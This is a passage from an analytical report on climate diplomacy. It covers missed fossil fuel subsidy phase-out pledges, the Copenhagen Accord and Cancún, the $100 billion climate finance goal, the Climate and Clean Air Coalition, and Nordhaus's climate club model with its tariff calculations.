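The G7 missed the deadline, and its members were subsidizing fossil fuels more than when they set it. Their subsidies rose from $66.8 billion in 2014 to $197 billion in 2022 and were still $133 billion in 2024, according to IISD (2026). On the IMF's broad measure, which includes damage that fuel prices don't cover, subsidies rose less, by 15% between 2016 and 2023, according to the German think tank FÖS (2025).

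Canada, Germany and Italy had adopted national deadlines of 2025 to match the G7's, and none has set a new one. TPI Centre's *Fossil fuel subsidies after 2025* (2026) found that only five of the 71 countries it assesses, none of them in the G7, have a future phase-out date: Austria, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal and Slovenia.

G20 leaders repeated the promise at every summit until 2017, when the first Trump administration objected and the other members put it in a separate document. It returned to the joint declaration in 2019, but leaders did not restate it at the 2025 summit in South Africa. The G7 leaders also left it out of their statements in 2025. The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and devoted the energy ministers' meeting to "energy abundance".

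Some governments are now pursuing the phase-out through a smaller group. Twelve countries launched the Coalition on Phasing Out Fossil Fuel Incentives Including Subsidies (COFFIS) at the UN climate conference in 2023, and it now has 17 members. Each promises to publish an inventory of its fossil fuel subsidies within a year of joining and a phase-out plan within two. By late 2025, seven members had published or updated an inventory, and Belgium and the Netherlands had also submitted plans.

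France and the United Kingdom once told the G20 that they had no subsidies to report, but as members they have now agreed to list them. Canada is the only other G20 country to join. China, India, Russia and Iran have not joined, and Clean Energy Wire's *Fossil fuel subsidy phase-out stalls* places all four among the largest subsidisers.

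## The Copenhagen Accord and the reaction against it, 2009 to 2010

The Major Economies Forum and the G20 made their promises outside the UN negotiations. At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, a group not much larger than either tried to write the UN agreement itself and asked everyone else to adopt it. About six governments refused, which blocked it because adoption required consensus. The UN adopted most of the same content a year later.

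Governments had given themselves two years to decide what would follow Kyoto's first emission limits, which ran out in 2012. They arrived in Copenhagen with a main draft of nearly 200 pages, containing thousands of brackets that marked disagreements, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). About 115 presidents and prime ministers were coming for the last few days, and some delegates thought no leader could negotiate from a draft like that.

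### The Danish draft

Denmark, the host, had written a shorter text of its own, and a version leaked on the second day of the conference. The Guardian's *Copenhagen climate summit in disarray after 'Danish text' leak* attributed it to a secretive group nicknamed "the circle of commitment", which the newspaper understood to include Britain, Denmark and the United States. The draft would have abandoned the Kyoto Protocol and given the World Bank effective control of climate finance. Developing countries also calculated that it would let rich countries emit 2.67 tonnes of carbon per person in 2050 while limiting poor countries to 1.44.

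Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese chair of the main bloc of developing countries (the G77 and China), complained that the draft was an attempt to treat rich and poor countries as equals, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Developing nations furious over climate text* (2009). The draft may have been less final than the headlines suggested. Dialogue Earth dated it to 27 November and reported that the Danes had since consulted both rich and poor countries about it. But from then on, many delegates distrusted anything from the Danish government.

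On 16 December the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took over as president of the conference, and the Danes announced they would present two compromise texts. Many developing countries insisted on working only from the drafts that all parties had written. The argument lasted a whole day, and Denmark gave in.

The following evening, the EU, Japan, the Marshall Islands and others proposed a "friends of the chair" group, a small representative group that UN chairs often convene to settle political disputes. The G77 replied that such a group would have to be open to anyone and that the negotiating blocs should choose their own representatives. Rajamani (2010), in *The Making and Unmaking of the Copenhagen Accord*, writes that some developing countries blocked several Danish attempts to get permission for a small group because they wanted its seats divided among political and ideological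 camps instead of the usual regions and coalitions. Denmark later went ahead with a small group without permission.

### The leaders' group and the five-country bargain

Rasmussen brought the leaders together anyway, in parallel with the official talks. Rajamani counts 28 parties in the group, including all the major emitters. Grenada spoke for the small island states, Lesotho for the least developed countries and Ethiopia for the African Union. Other counts run from 25 to about 30, and Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of the Accord, complained that Denmark never released a list of participants.

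The group had no member from ALBA, a left-wing alliance that included Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Rajamani presumes that Rasmussen left the ALBA countries out because they opposed carbon markets, among other things, and might have prevented any deal. She calls this a "calculated but misjudged risk".

The leaders at Copenhagen had still not reached agreement on the last day, Friday 18 December. According to an account in The New York Review of Books, Barack Obama wanted China to let other countries check whether it was meeting its targets, and the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, showed his displeasure by sending increasingly junior officials to meet him. Obama then walked uninvited into a meeting between Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, where the five settled the remaining points. No European leader was in the room, although the EU had come to Copenhagen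 asking for a legally binding treaty.

Obama announced the agreement to the press and flew home. Many delegates first read about it on the internet.

### What the Accord contained

The Copenhagen Accord was three pages long. Its main provisions were these:

- Countries would aim to keep warming below 2°C, the limit the Forum's leaders had recognised at L'Aquila. They would review the Accord by 2015 and consider 1.5°C then.
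- Each developed country would submit its own emission target for 2020 by 31 January 2010, and each developing country a list of actions. Two blank tables at the end left room for them.
- Developing countries would check their own actions and report every two years. Foreign governments could take part in "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. If a country received outside money or technology for an action, it would have to accept international checks on it.
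- Developed countries would provide close to $30 billion over 2010–2012 and jointly mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020.

The leaders set no target for global emissions in 2050 and no date for emissions to peak. Papua New Guinea blamed members of the G77 and China that had sent officials instead of leaders, and said those officials had removed much of the substance. The Accord therefore had a limit on warming and a list of voluntary pledges, but no way to ensure that the pledges were enough to meet the limit, a gap the Paris Agreement later shared.

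### The night session

The closing session began at three o'clock on Saturday morning. Rasmussen presented the Accord and gave the parties an hour to read it. Several delegates immediately objected, and the argument went on until after sunrise. At one point Claudia Salerno of Venezuela held up a bloodied hand and asked whether sovereign states had to bleed to be heard.

Delegates tried several ways to resolve the deadlock. Nicaragua proposed publishing the Accord as a submission from the countries that had written it, but India would not accept that status for a text its prime minister had negotiated. Britain wanted the conference to adopt the Accord and record the names of those who disagreed. Rasmussen replied that the consensus rule did not allow this, and he suspended the session at 8:03.

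After more bargaining on the floor, with help from UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, the Bahamian vice-president of the conference proposed at 10:35 that the conference "takes note" of the Accord, and the parties agreed. Taking note of a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it, so the Accord had no formal standing in the UN process, but governments that supported it could add their names.

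An American delegate put the number of opponents at "five or six". Earth Negotiations Bulletin named Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua as the leading objectors. It also reported strong criticism from Tuvalu and Sudan, although the spokespeople for their blocs, the small island states and Africa, both urged the conference to adopt the Accord. Giving each bloc a seat had not committed all its members to the result.

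### Objections to the procedure

Venezuela argued that the conference had never given the Danes a mandate to negotiate the text, and that only 25 of 192 countries had taken part. Tuvalu considered it disrespectful to announce a deal publicly before showing it to the conference. Bolivia, supported by Cuba, took offence at being given 60 minutes to decide on the lives of millions of people.

Some members of the drafting group also distanced themselves from the Accord. China's delegate questioned the legal meaning of associating with a text that a "very small group" had negotiated, though his own premier was one of the five leaders who had finished it. South Africa, whose leader was also one of the five, wanted the record to show that the Accord came from outside the UN process. Saudi Arabia confirmed that it had been in the room but strongly opposed making the Accord any more formal, according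 to Third World Resurgence.

Grenada, speaking for the small islands, defended the process as "sincere and legitimate", and Ethiopia and Algeria defended it on behalf of African countries. Most of the countries outside the small-group talks were ready to adopt the accord. Falkner's argument that outsiders may see a great-power group as a way to bypass them therefore applies to only some of these countries.

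### Objections to the content

Tuvalu criticised the Accord for lacking a scientific basis, an international insurance scheme and any guarantee that the Kyoto Protocol would continue. Bolivia wanted to limit warming to 1°C, to cut greenhouse gases by 49% by 2020 and to have rich countries pay 6% of their GDP into an adaptation fund. Sudan's delegate called the finance offer a bribe, though Norway pointed out that developing countries had asked for the money. The Sudanese delegate also said that accepting 2°C of warming meant asking Africa to sign an "incineration pact", and he compared the Accord's values to those behind the Holocaust. Several governments called on him to withdraw the comparison.

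Many supporters agreed that the text was weak. The Maldives wanted a limit of 1.5°C, for instance, and Senegal regretted that the Accord did not mention a second round of binding Kyoto targets. But they preferred to adopt the Accord and improve it later.

### Cancún adopts most of it

By the next conference, in Cancún in late 2010, over 140 countries had indicated their support for the Accord. According to I4CE's *What should we take away from Cancun*, 87 of them, accounting for 82% of global greenhouse gas emissions, had submitted a target or a list of actions.

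Supporting the Accord committed governments to little, since they wrote their own pledges and faced no penalty for missing them. They may also have worried about losing money, as a senior EU official suggested that countries that did not fully support the Accord might not qualify for the new funds, though Britain said it had no such plan. China and India at first submitted their domestic plans without mentioning the Accord. The count of 140 is good evidence that few governments wanted the Accord to fail, but weaker evidence that its supporters liked it.

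Mexico, which hosted the Cancún conference, set out to avoid Denmark's mistakes. Patricia Espinosa, the conference president, told delegates every day that "there is no Mexican text" and that every party was welcome at every meeting. Her team still used small groups to reach compromises, including pairs of ministers from rich and poor countries, but reported back regularly in open sessions. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010), all but one of the 194 parties supported the outcome.

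Only Bolivia objected, saying that the new pledges would replace binding targets. Third World Network reported that Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, argued that there can be no consensus while a party explicitly objects. Espinosa overruled him, to loud applause. The Cancún Agreements brought the Accord's pledges, reviews and finance promises formally into the UN process. They also set up the Green Climate Fund, which the Accord had called for, and added a framework for adapting to climate change and some reassurance about Kyoto's future.

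### Whether exclusion or content caused the backlash

Rajamani's account suggests that exclusion mattered a lot. The four leading objectors all belonged to the alliance that Rasmussen had left out, and three of them accepted much the same content a year later, after a more open process. Papua New Guinea also called Copenhagen a procedural failure, but it blamed the consensus rule, which let a few countries block the rest.

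During the conference, the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky suggested in Opinio Juris' *The Illegitimacy of “Legitimacy”* (2009) that some countries might be using procedural objections to prevent an agreement on substance. This fits Saudi Arabia fairly well, since it had a seat in the leaders' group and had long insisted on consensus. The Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *The International Climate Change Regime* rejects the idea that better chairing would have solved the problem, and attributes the failure to more fundamental difficulties in the UN talks.

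Exclusion alone can't explain the objections. Sudan was in the drafting group, according to Rajamani's list, yet it denounced the Accord more harshly than anyone. Bolivia was able to participate fully in Cancún and still rejected the outcome. But openness wasn't the only difference between Cancún and Copenhagen. The text had improved, expectations were lower, and many delegates feared that a second failure would lead governments to abandon the UN for informal groups. Espinosa also had to overrule only one objector, while Rasmussen had faced about six.

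Most likely, Bolivia and Sudan would have objected to the content anyway, and the secrecy gave them allies and a respectable argument. Denmark's choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the countries it left out might have stopped the leaders from agreeing on anything. But the Danes could have shown the text to the conference before the press heard about it and given delegates more than an hour to read it.

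### The $100 billion promise

Developed countries jointly promised the $100 billion, and the Accord did not divide the sum among them. No single government could therefore be shown to have broken the promise, and each could hope that the others would pay more. The Accord also allowed the money to come from "a wide variety of sources", private as well as public. Since 2015 the OECD has kept the official count, at the donors' request.

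| Year | Climate finance provided and mobilised |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About $83 billion |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion |

The first two figures come from the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2021* (2023) and the last two from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Donors first reached the goal in 2022, two years late, according to IISD's *Developed Countries Surpass USD 100 Billion in Climate Finance in 2022*. Governments had agreed in Paris to continue the goal through 2025, and the OECD does not expect to have figures for 2025 before 2027.

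Critics accept that the donors met the goal but question what they counted. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reports that most of the public money is loans, which the recipients have to repay. Low-income countries received only 7% of the 2024 total. Private finance made up $30.5 billion of that total, a third more than the year before. Climate Action Network International's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026) notes that donors have been cutting their aid budgets steeply since 2024, so some of the climate money may have come at the expense of other aid.

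The promise probably raised spending, because developing countries could hold donors to a specific number at every conference. Nobody knows how much of the money would have flowed without it. In November 2024 governments agreed on a successor goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead".

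## The Climate and Clean Air Coalition, 2012 to 2026

In February 2012, Bangladesh, Canada, Ghana, Mexico, Sweden and the United States founded the Climate and Clean Air Coalition with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). It works on short-lived climate pollutants, a narrower subject than the whole of climate policy, which governments had argued over at Copenhagen two years earlier. These pollutants are methane, black carbon (a major component of soot), ground-level ozone and some HFCs. They warm the climate strongly but leave the air within days to decades, whereas much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays there for centuries.

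The Coalition had 102 state partners by the end of 2025, so its history shows what happens when a small group keeps recruiting.

### Why these pollutants suit a separate coalition

Cuts in short-lived pollutants take effect quickly. If the world emits 100 tonnes a year of a gas that lasts ten years on average, the air will eventually hold about 1,000 tonnes of it. If emissions then fall to 70 tonnes a year, the amount in the air falls towards 700 tonnes, with nearly two-thirds of the drop in the first ten years. For black carbon, which lasts only days to weeks, the drop is almost immediate. A 30% cut in carbon dioxide emissions would only slow the rise in the amount in the air, because most of what people emitted earlier is still there.

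A country that cuts this pollution also gets more of the benefit itself. Soot causes heart and lung disease, mostly near its source, and ozone damages crops. A city that cleans up its diesel buses therefore benefits even if no other city does the same. Keohane and Victor had counted such local benefits among the reasons states cooperate.

The UN climate treaties also did not cover black carbon or ozone. They covered methane and HFCs, but governments usually added these to carbon dioxide in a single total, so no one had to give them special attention.

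### The 16 measures

The Coalition grew out of the *Integrated Assessment of Black Carbon and Tropospheric Ozone* (2011), which more than 50 scientists and other experts prepared for UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization. They estimated how each of about 2,000 pollution controls would affect all the gases and particles that a source emits. They dropped any that would clean the air but add to warming, such as controls aimed mainly at sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that reflect sunlight. Sixteen of the remaining measures provided about 90% of the climate benefit of all 2,000.

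| Pollutant | Sector | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | Coal, oil and gas | Capture gas from coal mines; capture gas and stop leaks at oil and gas fields; reduce leaks from long-distance pipelines |
| Methane | Waste | Treat organic waste and collect landfill gas; upgrade sewage treatment |
| Methane | Farming | Process manure in digesters; let air into flooded rice fields from time to time |
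| Black carbon | Transport | Fit particle filters to diesel vehicles; remove the dirtiest vehicles |
| Black carbon | Homes | Burn coal briquettes instead of coal; use pellet stoves in industrialised countries; use cleaner wood stoves in developing countries; switch cooking there to modern fuels |
| Black carbon | Industry | Replace traditional brick kilns; replace traditional coke ovens |
| Black carbon | Farming | Ban the burning of crop waste in fields |

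If every country carried out all 16 measures by 2030, the world in 2050 would be about 0.5°C cooler (range 0.2 to 0.7°C) than under the policies of the time. The measures would also prevent about 2.4 million early deaths a year and save 52 million tonnes of staple crops, though both ranges are wide. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition now cites 0.6°C of avoided warming, which assumes the world also eliminates almost all HFCs by 2050.

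These are estimates of what is technically possible, and UNEP and WMO did not assume that full implementation everywhere was feasible. They were also more confident about methane than about black carbon, because the fires and engines that emit black carbon also emit particles that cool the climate, and most controls remove both.

Over half of the avoided warming came from the methane measures. This weakens the argument about local benefits, because methane lasts long enough to spread around the world, and a country that cuts it shares the climate and ozone benefits with everyone else. The local benefits are therefore greatest for soot, whose effect on global warming is least certain.

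Many of the measures should still pay for themselves, for instance because a company can sell the gas it captures. *Assessment of Actions to Support the Work of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition* (Shine, 2018) cites a UNEP estimate that about half of the emission reductions would save money over the lifetime of the equipment. If so, free-riding can't be the main reason governments had not acted. New equipment has to be bought before it saves any money, and many sources are small and scattered, like cooking stoves and brick kilns. The ministries responsible for air quality and climate change also often did not work together. The Coalition was designed mainly to address problems like these.

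Some people involved in the UN talks at first saw the Coalition as a rival and a distraction from cutting carbon dioxide. The 2011 assessment gives them some support, since it found that starting the measures 20 years later would make only a modest difference to long-run warming. But it also found that even fairly aggressive carbon dioxide cuts would do little to slow warming for the first 20 to 30 years. A government that wants to limit warming in both periods therefore has to cut carbon dioxide and short-lived pollutants.

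### From six governments to 102

The Coalition started with $15 million (Scientific American, *U.S. Joins Coalition to Cut Methane and Soot*). The United States promised $12 million (The Hindu, *U.S. launches new coalition to fight climate change*). Within ten weeks, Colombia, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, the European Commission and the World Bank had joined (World Bank, 2012). The Coalition had 58 state partners by May 2015 and 70 by 2020. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 102, along with 104 other partners such as development banks, research institutes and campaign groups.

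Joining requires little of a government. It endorses the Coalition's founding framework and proposes some action on the pollutants, and the existing partners approve its application. There is no fee, and neither the members nor the Coalition as a whole has an emission target. Shine, who studied Ireland's membership, concluded that Ireland could participate "as much or as little as it wants".

In this report's terms, the Coalition is closest to a pledge coalition, but it also offers money and expertise. Developing countries that join can get help with projects and planning. Unlike a strict club, the Coalition also gives some of this help to non-members and publishes many of its tools online.

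UNEP hosts the secretariat in Paris, and 21 donors have paid into the Coalition's fund since 2022. The Coalition therefore depends less on the United States than the Major Economies Forum did, even though the United States promised most of the initial money. Brazil and Britain now co-chair the Coalition, which also serves as the secretariat for the Global Methane Pledge.

### Money, plans and sector programmes

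Donors pay voluntarily into a trust fund. The partners approve a work plan and budget each year, and a board oversees the spending. From 2012 to 2021 the Coalition allocated $65 million to projects and $19 million to meetings, publicity and the secretariat. Between 2022 and 2025 it committed another $51 million to 196 projects in 91 countries, an average of about $260,000 per project. Its 2025 budget was $25 million, about one five-thousandth of the climate finance the OECD counted for 2024. That is enough to pay for experts, training and demonstration projects, but not for replacing a country's brick kilns or garbage trucks.

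Much of the work consists of helping governments plan. Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *A Decade of National Planning and Institutional Strengthening* (2022) describes how this worked in Ghana, one of 37 countries to receive such help by then:

1. Officials from the environment, transport, energy, land, finance and health ministries agreed on which data to use. The data went into an inventory of the country's main sources of pollution.
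2. They used planning software to estimate how different policies would change emissions and what this would do for health, crops and the climate.
3. They wrote a national plan with 16 measures of their own, including access to two million efficient cookstoves, a 40% reduction in forest burning and soot-free buses in Accra.
4. They aligned the plan with Ghana's NDC, its climate plan under the Paris Agreement.

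The link from planning to binding rules is weaker. In 2017 the Coalition reported that it had played a part in 11 laws, regulations or standards on diesel, waste and bricks in eight countries, including Ghana, but that part could have been large or small. In 2022 Daniel Benefor of Ghana's Environmental Protection Agency said the country was looking for the resources to carry out its plan.

Colombia provides better evidence that the Coalition changed what a government did. After Coalition-supported research into its emissions, Colombia promised to cut black carbon by 40% by 2030, an unusual target for an NDC. The official who coordinated the NDC update said the country would not have been discussing such goals without the Coalition's help. However, Colombia expects half of the reduction to come from its measures against greenhouse gases, and only the other half from measures aimed specifically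 at black carbon.

The sector programmes bring together specialists on farming, waste, fossil fuels, cooling, household energy and heavy vehicles. Some of their work is useful coordination that a single ministry could easily miss. For example, high-sulphur diesel damages the engines of trucks built to the Euro IV emission standard, so a government has to change its fuel and vehicle rules together. UNEP, with the Coalition's support, helped Cambodia prepare to do this. Other projects are demonstrations, such as more efficient brick kilns in Nepal after the 2015 earthquake. A newer programme aims to help up to 20 fossil-fuel-producing countries write methane regulations.

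According to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Our Impact*, the Coalition campaigned for the 2016 Kigali Amendment, and its partners were among the first to ratify it. The amendment added HFCs to the ozone treaty and committed countries to phase them down. The Coalition's share of the credit is hard to judge, because more than 100 countries already supported action on HFCs under that treaty by about 2015, and the Major Economies Forum's defenders say the Forum deserves some of it.

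### What the evaluations found

In 2018, researchers interviewed 14 people who worked with or for the Coalition, including member government officials, secretariat staff, scientists and campaigners. The members they spoke to valued the network and the technical advice. Most thought the Coalition's great strength was putting short-lived pollutants on the political agenda, and several found its meetings more productive than the UN talks because governments and specialists could speak informally.

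They were less happy with the results. Many thought emission cuts were coming too slowly, and some complained that a number of partners did nothing or had become less active. The Coalition had no apparent plans to penalise or expel them. A group without penalties can attract free-riders even on an issue where free-riding should be less tempting.

The researchers did not try to measure the Coalition's effect on emissions. The data do not exist for many of its projects. For instance, hardly anyone has measured how much soot traditional brick kilns emit in large parts of Asia, Africa and South America. Where the Coalition only advised on a policy, it is also hard to say how much of the result was due to its advice. The Coalition reported a cut of 12,668 tonnes of methane from oil and gas in 2016–2017, but people emit more than 300 million tonnes a year.

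These interviews probably give a favourable picture of the Coalition, because most interviewees came from member organisations and the researchers had taken part in Coalition activities. That makes the complaints about inactive members more believable, since neither the interviewees nor the researchers had much reason to exaggerate them.

The Irish study is narrower. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency commissioned Shine in 2015 to review the Coalition's work and see how Ireland could contribute. She read the Coalition's publications, interviewed officials and members, and discussed a draft with Irish experts. She found relevant activity in Ireland in every area she examined, but this is weak evidence of the Coalition's influence. She asked officials in interviews whether they had any existing or planned actions that "ought to be captured as contributions to the CCAC". This could include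 policies that predate Ireland's membership, such as its restrictions on smoky coal. Counting such policies as contributions is reasonable if the aim is to share experience, but they would have existed without the Coalition.

Her report also lists national actions that the Coalition had "catalysed" by 2015, including Norwegian rules on landfill waste and American restrictions on HFCs. Both countries had capable environment ministries and were among the Coalition's main donors, so it seems at least as likely that they brought these policies to the Coalition as that they got them from it.

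### Expected results and completed ones

The Coalition's own figures need careful reading. Its 2025 report opens by crediting its projects with contributing to 153 national and sectoral strategies that governments have adopted or are carrying out. The report later lists the same number among the results the Coalition expects by 2028, most of them from projects still running.

The 28 projects it had completed by then produced much less. They led to 14 national plans, 23 methane roadmaps and 13 plans for particular sectors. They also led to four new or improved policies and regulations and three improved systems for measuring and reporting emissions. The Coalition expects the full set of projects to lead to 37 new or improved laws and regulations and 46 improved systems by 2028. The gap is partly because the first projects to finish were mostly meant to produce plans. None of these figures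 measures a fall in emissions. In the terms set out at the beginning of this report, plans are output, and even a new regulation is an outcome only once people obey it.

The report also found that 92% of the countries in the Paris Agreement have measures in their NDCs that target major sources of black carbon, but only 5% of countries mention the benefit of cutting black carbon. Most of the rest probably chose these measures for other reasons, such as saving fuel, so the measures may owe little to the coalition's decade-long effort to draw attention to black carbon.

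The Coalition seems to know that it has produced more plans than action. Its *Annual report 2023* (2023) noted a gap between commitments and action worldwide. According to the Coalition's *CCAC Trust Fund*, it raised its annual budget to $43 million for 2026 to pay for a programme that puts coordination teams inside governments and helps those governments write and enforce rules. The first seven countries are Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. The Coalition aims to reach at least 30 countries by 2030, for which it still needs to raise about $150 million.

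### Whether growth made agreement harder

By the time of the 2018 interviews, the Coalition had 145 partners with different aims. Some had joined for scientific advice and others for project money. Some cared only about diesel, methane or health, while others wanted the Coalition to focus on sending a political message to the UN talks. The researchers suggested that this diversity might explain why the Coalition had so few concrete goals, and they compared it to the large UN forums it was supposed to complement.

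The case for adding members is that a coalition can't do much about a pollutant if the main emitters stay outside. In 2018 several members wanted China, Brazil and Indonesia to join because cuts there would have a large effect. Brazil has since joined and now co-chairs the Coalition, and Indonesia joined in 2025. China appears to remain outside, although it co-hosted a summit on methane and similar gases at the 2025 COP. The Coalition's 2025 report gives its partners' share of global emissions of these pollutants as about 70% in one place and about 60% in another, up from around half in 2020.

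Coverage matters less here than it would in a treaty, though, because the 60% or 70% is the share that members emit, and joining does not commit them to reduce it. Growth does not fully explain the lack of targets either. The White House's *Multi-National Partnership to Benefit Climate, Health, and Agriculture* (2012) already described the Coalition as a voluntary partnership when it had six state members. More likely, the Coalition was able to grow because it asked so little of members, and growth then made it harder to ask for more.

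For much of the Coalition's work this is not a serious problem. Ghana can write a soot plan without Japan's agreement, and each new member can use the same software and advice. The main drawback of growth is that a small fund has to cover more countries. The problem is more serious for common commitments. Some of the people interviewed in 2018 expected the most active members to form a smaller group, and something like this has begun to happen. At the 2025 COP, 11 countries signed a British-led statement committing them to near-zero methane emissions from fossil fuel production.

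## Nordhaus's climate club and the models that followed, 2015 to 2026

The Climate and Clean Air Coalition grew by asking little of its members. In January 2015 the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a much more demanding club, which would also put a tariff on nonmembers. He described it in *Climate Clubs*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association (Nordhaus 2015).

No government has founded such a club (the G7's later Climate Club has no tariff on outsiders), so the evidence comes from economic models. These can show whether a country would gain by joining under stated assumptions, but not whether real governments would behave as assumed.

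### The carbon price a country sets alone

In Nordhaus's model, a country's welfare is its output minus the cost of cutting emissions and the climate damage it suffers. The cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut. Damage rises in proportion to global emissions.

Let γ be the damage, in dollars, that one tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and let θ be a country's share of world output. Nordhaus assumes that damage falls on countries in proportion to their output, so each tonne costs this country θ × γ. If its government cares only about national welfare, it will cut emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost more than θ × γ. It can do this by setting a carbon price:

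price set alone = θ × γ

If γ is $25, a country with 20% of world output will choose a carbon price of $5, and one with 2% will choose 50 cents. The best price for the world is $25 in both countries, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it.

The world average carbon price weights each country's price, θγ, by its share of world output, θ. The average is therefore the efficient price, γ, multiplied by the sum of the squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl index. With ten equal countries, the index is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. For the world's actual economies it is about 12%, so countries acting alone would set an average carbon price of about 12% of the efficient one.

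This simple version assumes that every country emits the same amount per dollar of output. A more detailed model with 12 regions gave almost the same answer, 11%. Nordhaus thought the result was a fair first approximation of climate policy in 2015.

### Why coalitions without penalties stay small

Two countries can improve on this if each agrees to count the other's damage as well as its own. Nordhaus explains why attempts to expand such an agreement country by country to the whole world usually fail, and a small example shows the arithmetic.

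Suppose all countries are identical. Every country gains $2 billion from each unit of emissions that any country cuts, and cutting q units costs a country q² billion dollars. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost another $3 billion and bring it only $2 billion. A coalition of four counts the benefit to all four members, so each cuts four units. In general, each member cuts as many units as the coalition has members.

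If one member leaves, it goes back to cutting one unit. The others now have one fewer country to care about, so each cuts one unit less. The table shows what the leaver gains and loses.

| Members before one leaves | Costs the leaver saves | Climate benefits it loses | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3 billion | $4 billion | No |
| 3 | $8 billion | $8 billion | Makes no difference |
| 4 | $15 billion | $12 billion | Yes |
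| 10 | $99 billion | $36 billion | Yes |

As the coalition grows, it becomes more ambitious, so membership costs more and leaving becomes more tempting. This result holds however many countries there are. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, which would double the average carbon price but leave it at a fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States may have been such a pair.

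He sums up earlier research as finding that climate coalitions are "either small or shallow". A coalition can grow if it demands little of its members, as the Climate and Clean Air Coalition did.

If a country leaves, the remaining members could try to punish it by cutting their own emissions less, but they would suffer from the extra warming too. Nordhaus therefore looked for a penalty outside climate policy, in trade.

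### The rules of the club

Members of Nordhaus's club would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a tonne. Each could reach it with a carbon tax, a market in emission permits or both. They would also charge a uniform penalty tariff, perhaps 2%, on all imports from non-members. Very poor countries would be exempt until they reached middle income.

Nordhaus preferred a penalty tariff to a border adjustment because most emissions don't come from producing exports. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power plants. The penalty tariff is aimed at a country's total emissions.

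Most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, but a small tariff can leave a large importer better off. When the importer buys less, foreign sellers lower their prices, so they in effect pay part of the tariff. The tariff also discourages some worthwhile trade, and this loss grows with the square of the rate. At low rates the gain exceeds the loss, so club members would want to carry out their threat.

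Nordhaus ruled out payments between members because disputes over how to divide the gains can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three countries gain 300 units by cooperating and start by taking 100 each, but any two of them can agree on a new split. Two can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can make a better offer to one of those two, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. A single carbon price leaves them less to bargain over.

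### The American decision

Nordhaus illustrates the club with a choice facing the United States when the carbon price is $25, all other high-income countries have joined, and the rest of the world has not. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | Cost of cutting emissions | Damage avoided | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, US joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
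| No tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff, US joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| 4% tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Nordhaus estimates that joining the club leaves the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff.

The second figure, $44.1 billion, combines two benefits and a cost. By joining, the United States avoids $15.6 billion in losses from other members' tariffs and gains $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on countries still outside, such as China and India, but it also bears the $8.2 billion that joining costs without a tariff. The gains from its own tariffs shrink as outsiders join and disappear if everyone does. The incentive to join is therefore largest while the club is incomplete, although the club's purpose is to include everyone.

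Nordhaus also calculates the opposite case, in which every other region is a member and only the United States is considering leaving. A 2% tariff would then cost it $10 billion a year. Leaving would still save it the $8.2 billion, since in this model a tonne of emissions does the same damage however many countries are cutting theirs. The United States would therefore stay, but it would gain less than $2 billion a year by doing so. A higher tariff would increase that gain.

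He found that a 2% tariff was also roughly proportionate to the harm. If the United States stayed out, it would emit about 800 million tonnes more each year and do $16 billion of damage to other countries. Across all 15 regions in the model, the damage totals $124 billion and the tariff penalties total $102 billion.

### Forty-four versions of the club

Nordhaus then tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. In each version, he assumed that the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide equalled the carbon price. A computer program started with some set of members and picked groups of regions at random to join or leave the club. It kept a change if every region in the group gained from it, and stopped when it could find no more such changes.

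No region joined any version without a tariff. When Nordhaus started from the countries that had targets under the Kyoto Protocol, again without penalties, the coalition collapsed every time. With tariffs, the result depended on the carbon price:

| Carbon price | Emission cut if every region joins | What the tariff achieves |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most regions join even at very low rates |
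| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at about 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | At 5% or more, the club gets over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price. Quadrupling the price quadruples the emissions cut, and since costs rise with the square of the cut, joining becomes about 16 times as expensive. For the United States, the cost would rise from $8.2 billion to roughly $130 billion, while the penalty from a given tariff would stay the same. If a 2% tariff costs the United States $10 billion, a 10% tariff might cost it about $50 billion, still far less than joining. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target because so few regions joined.

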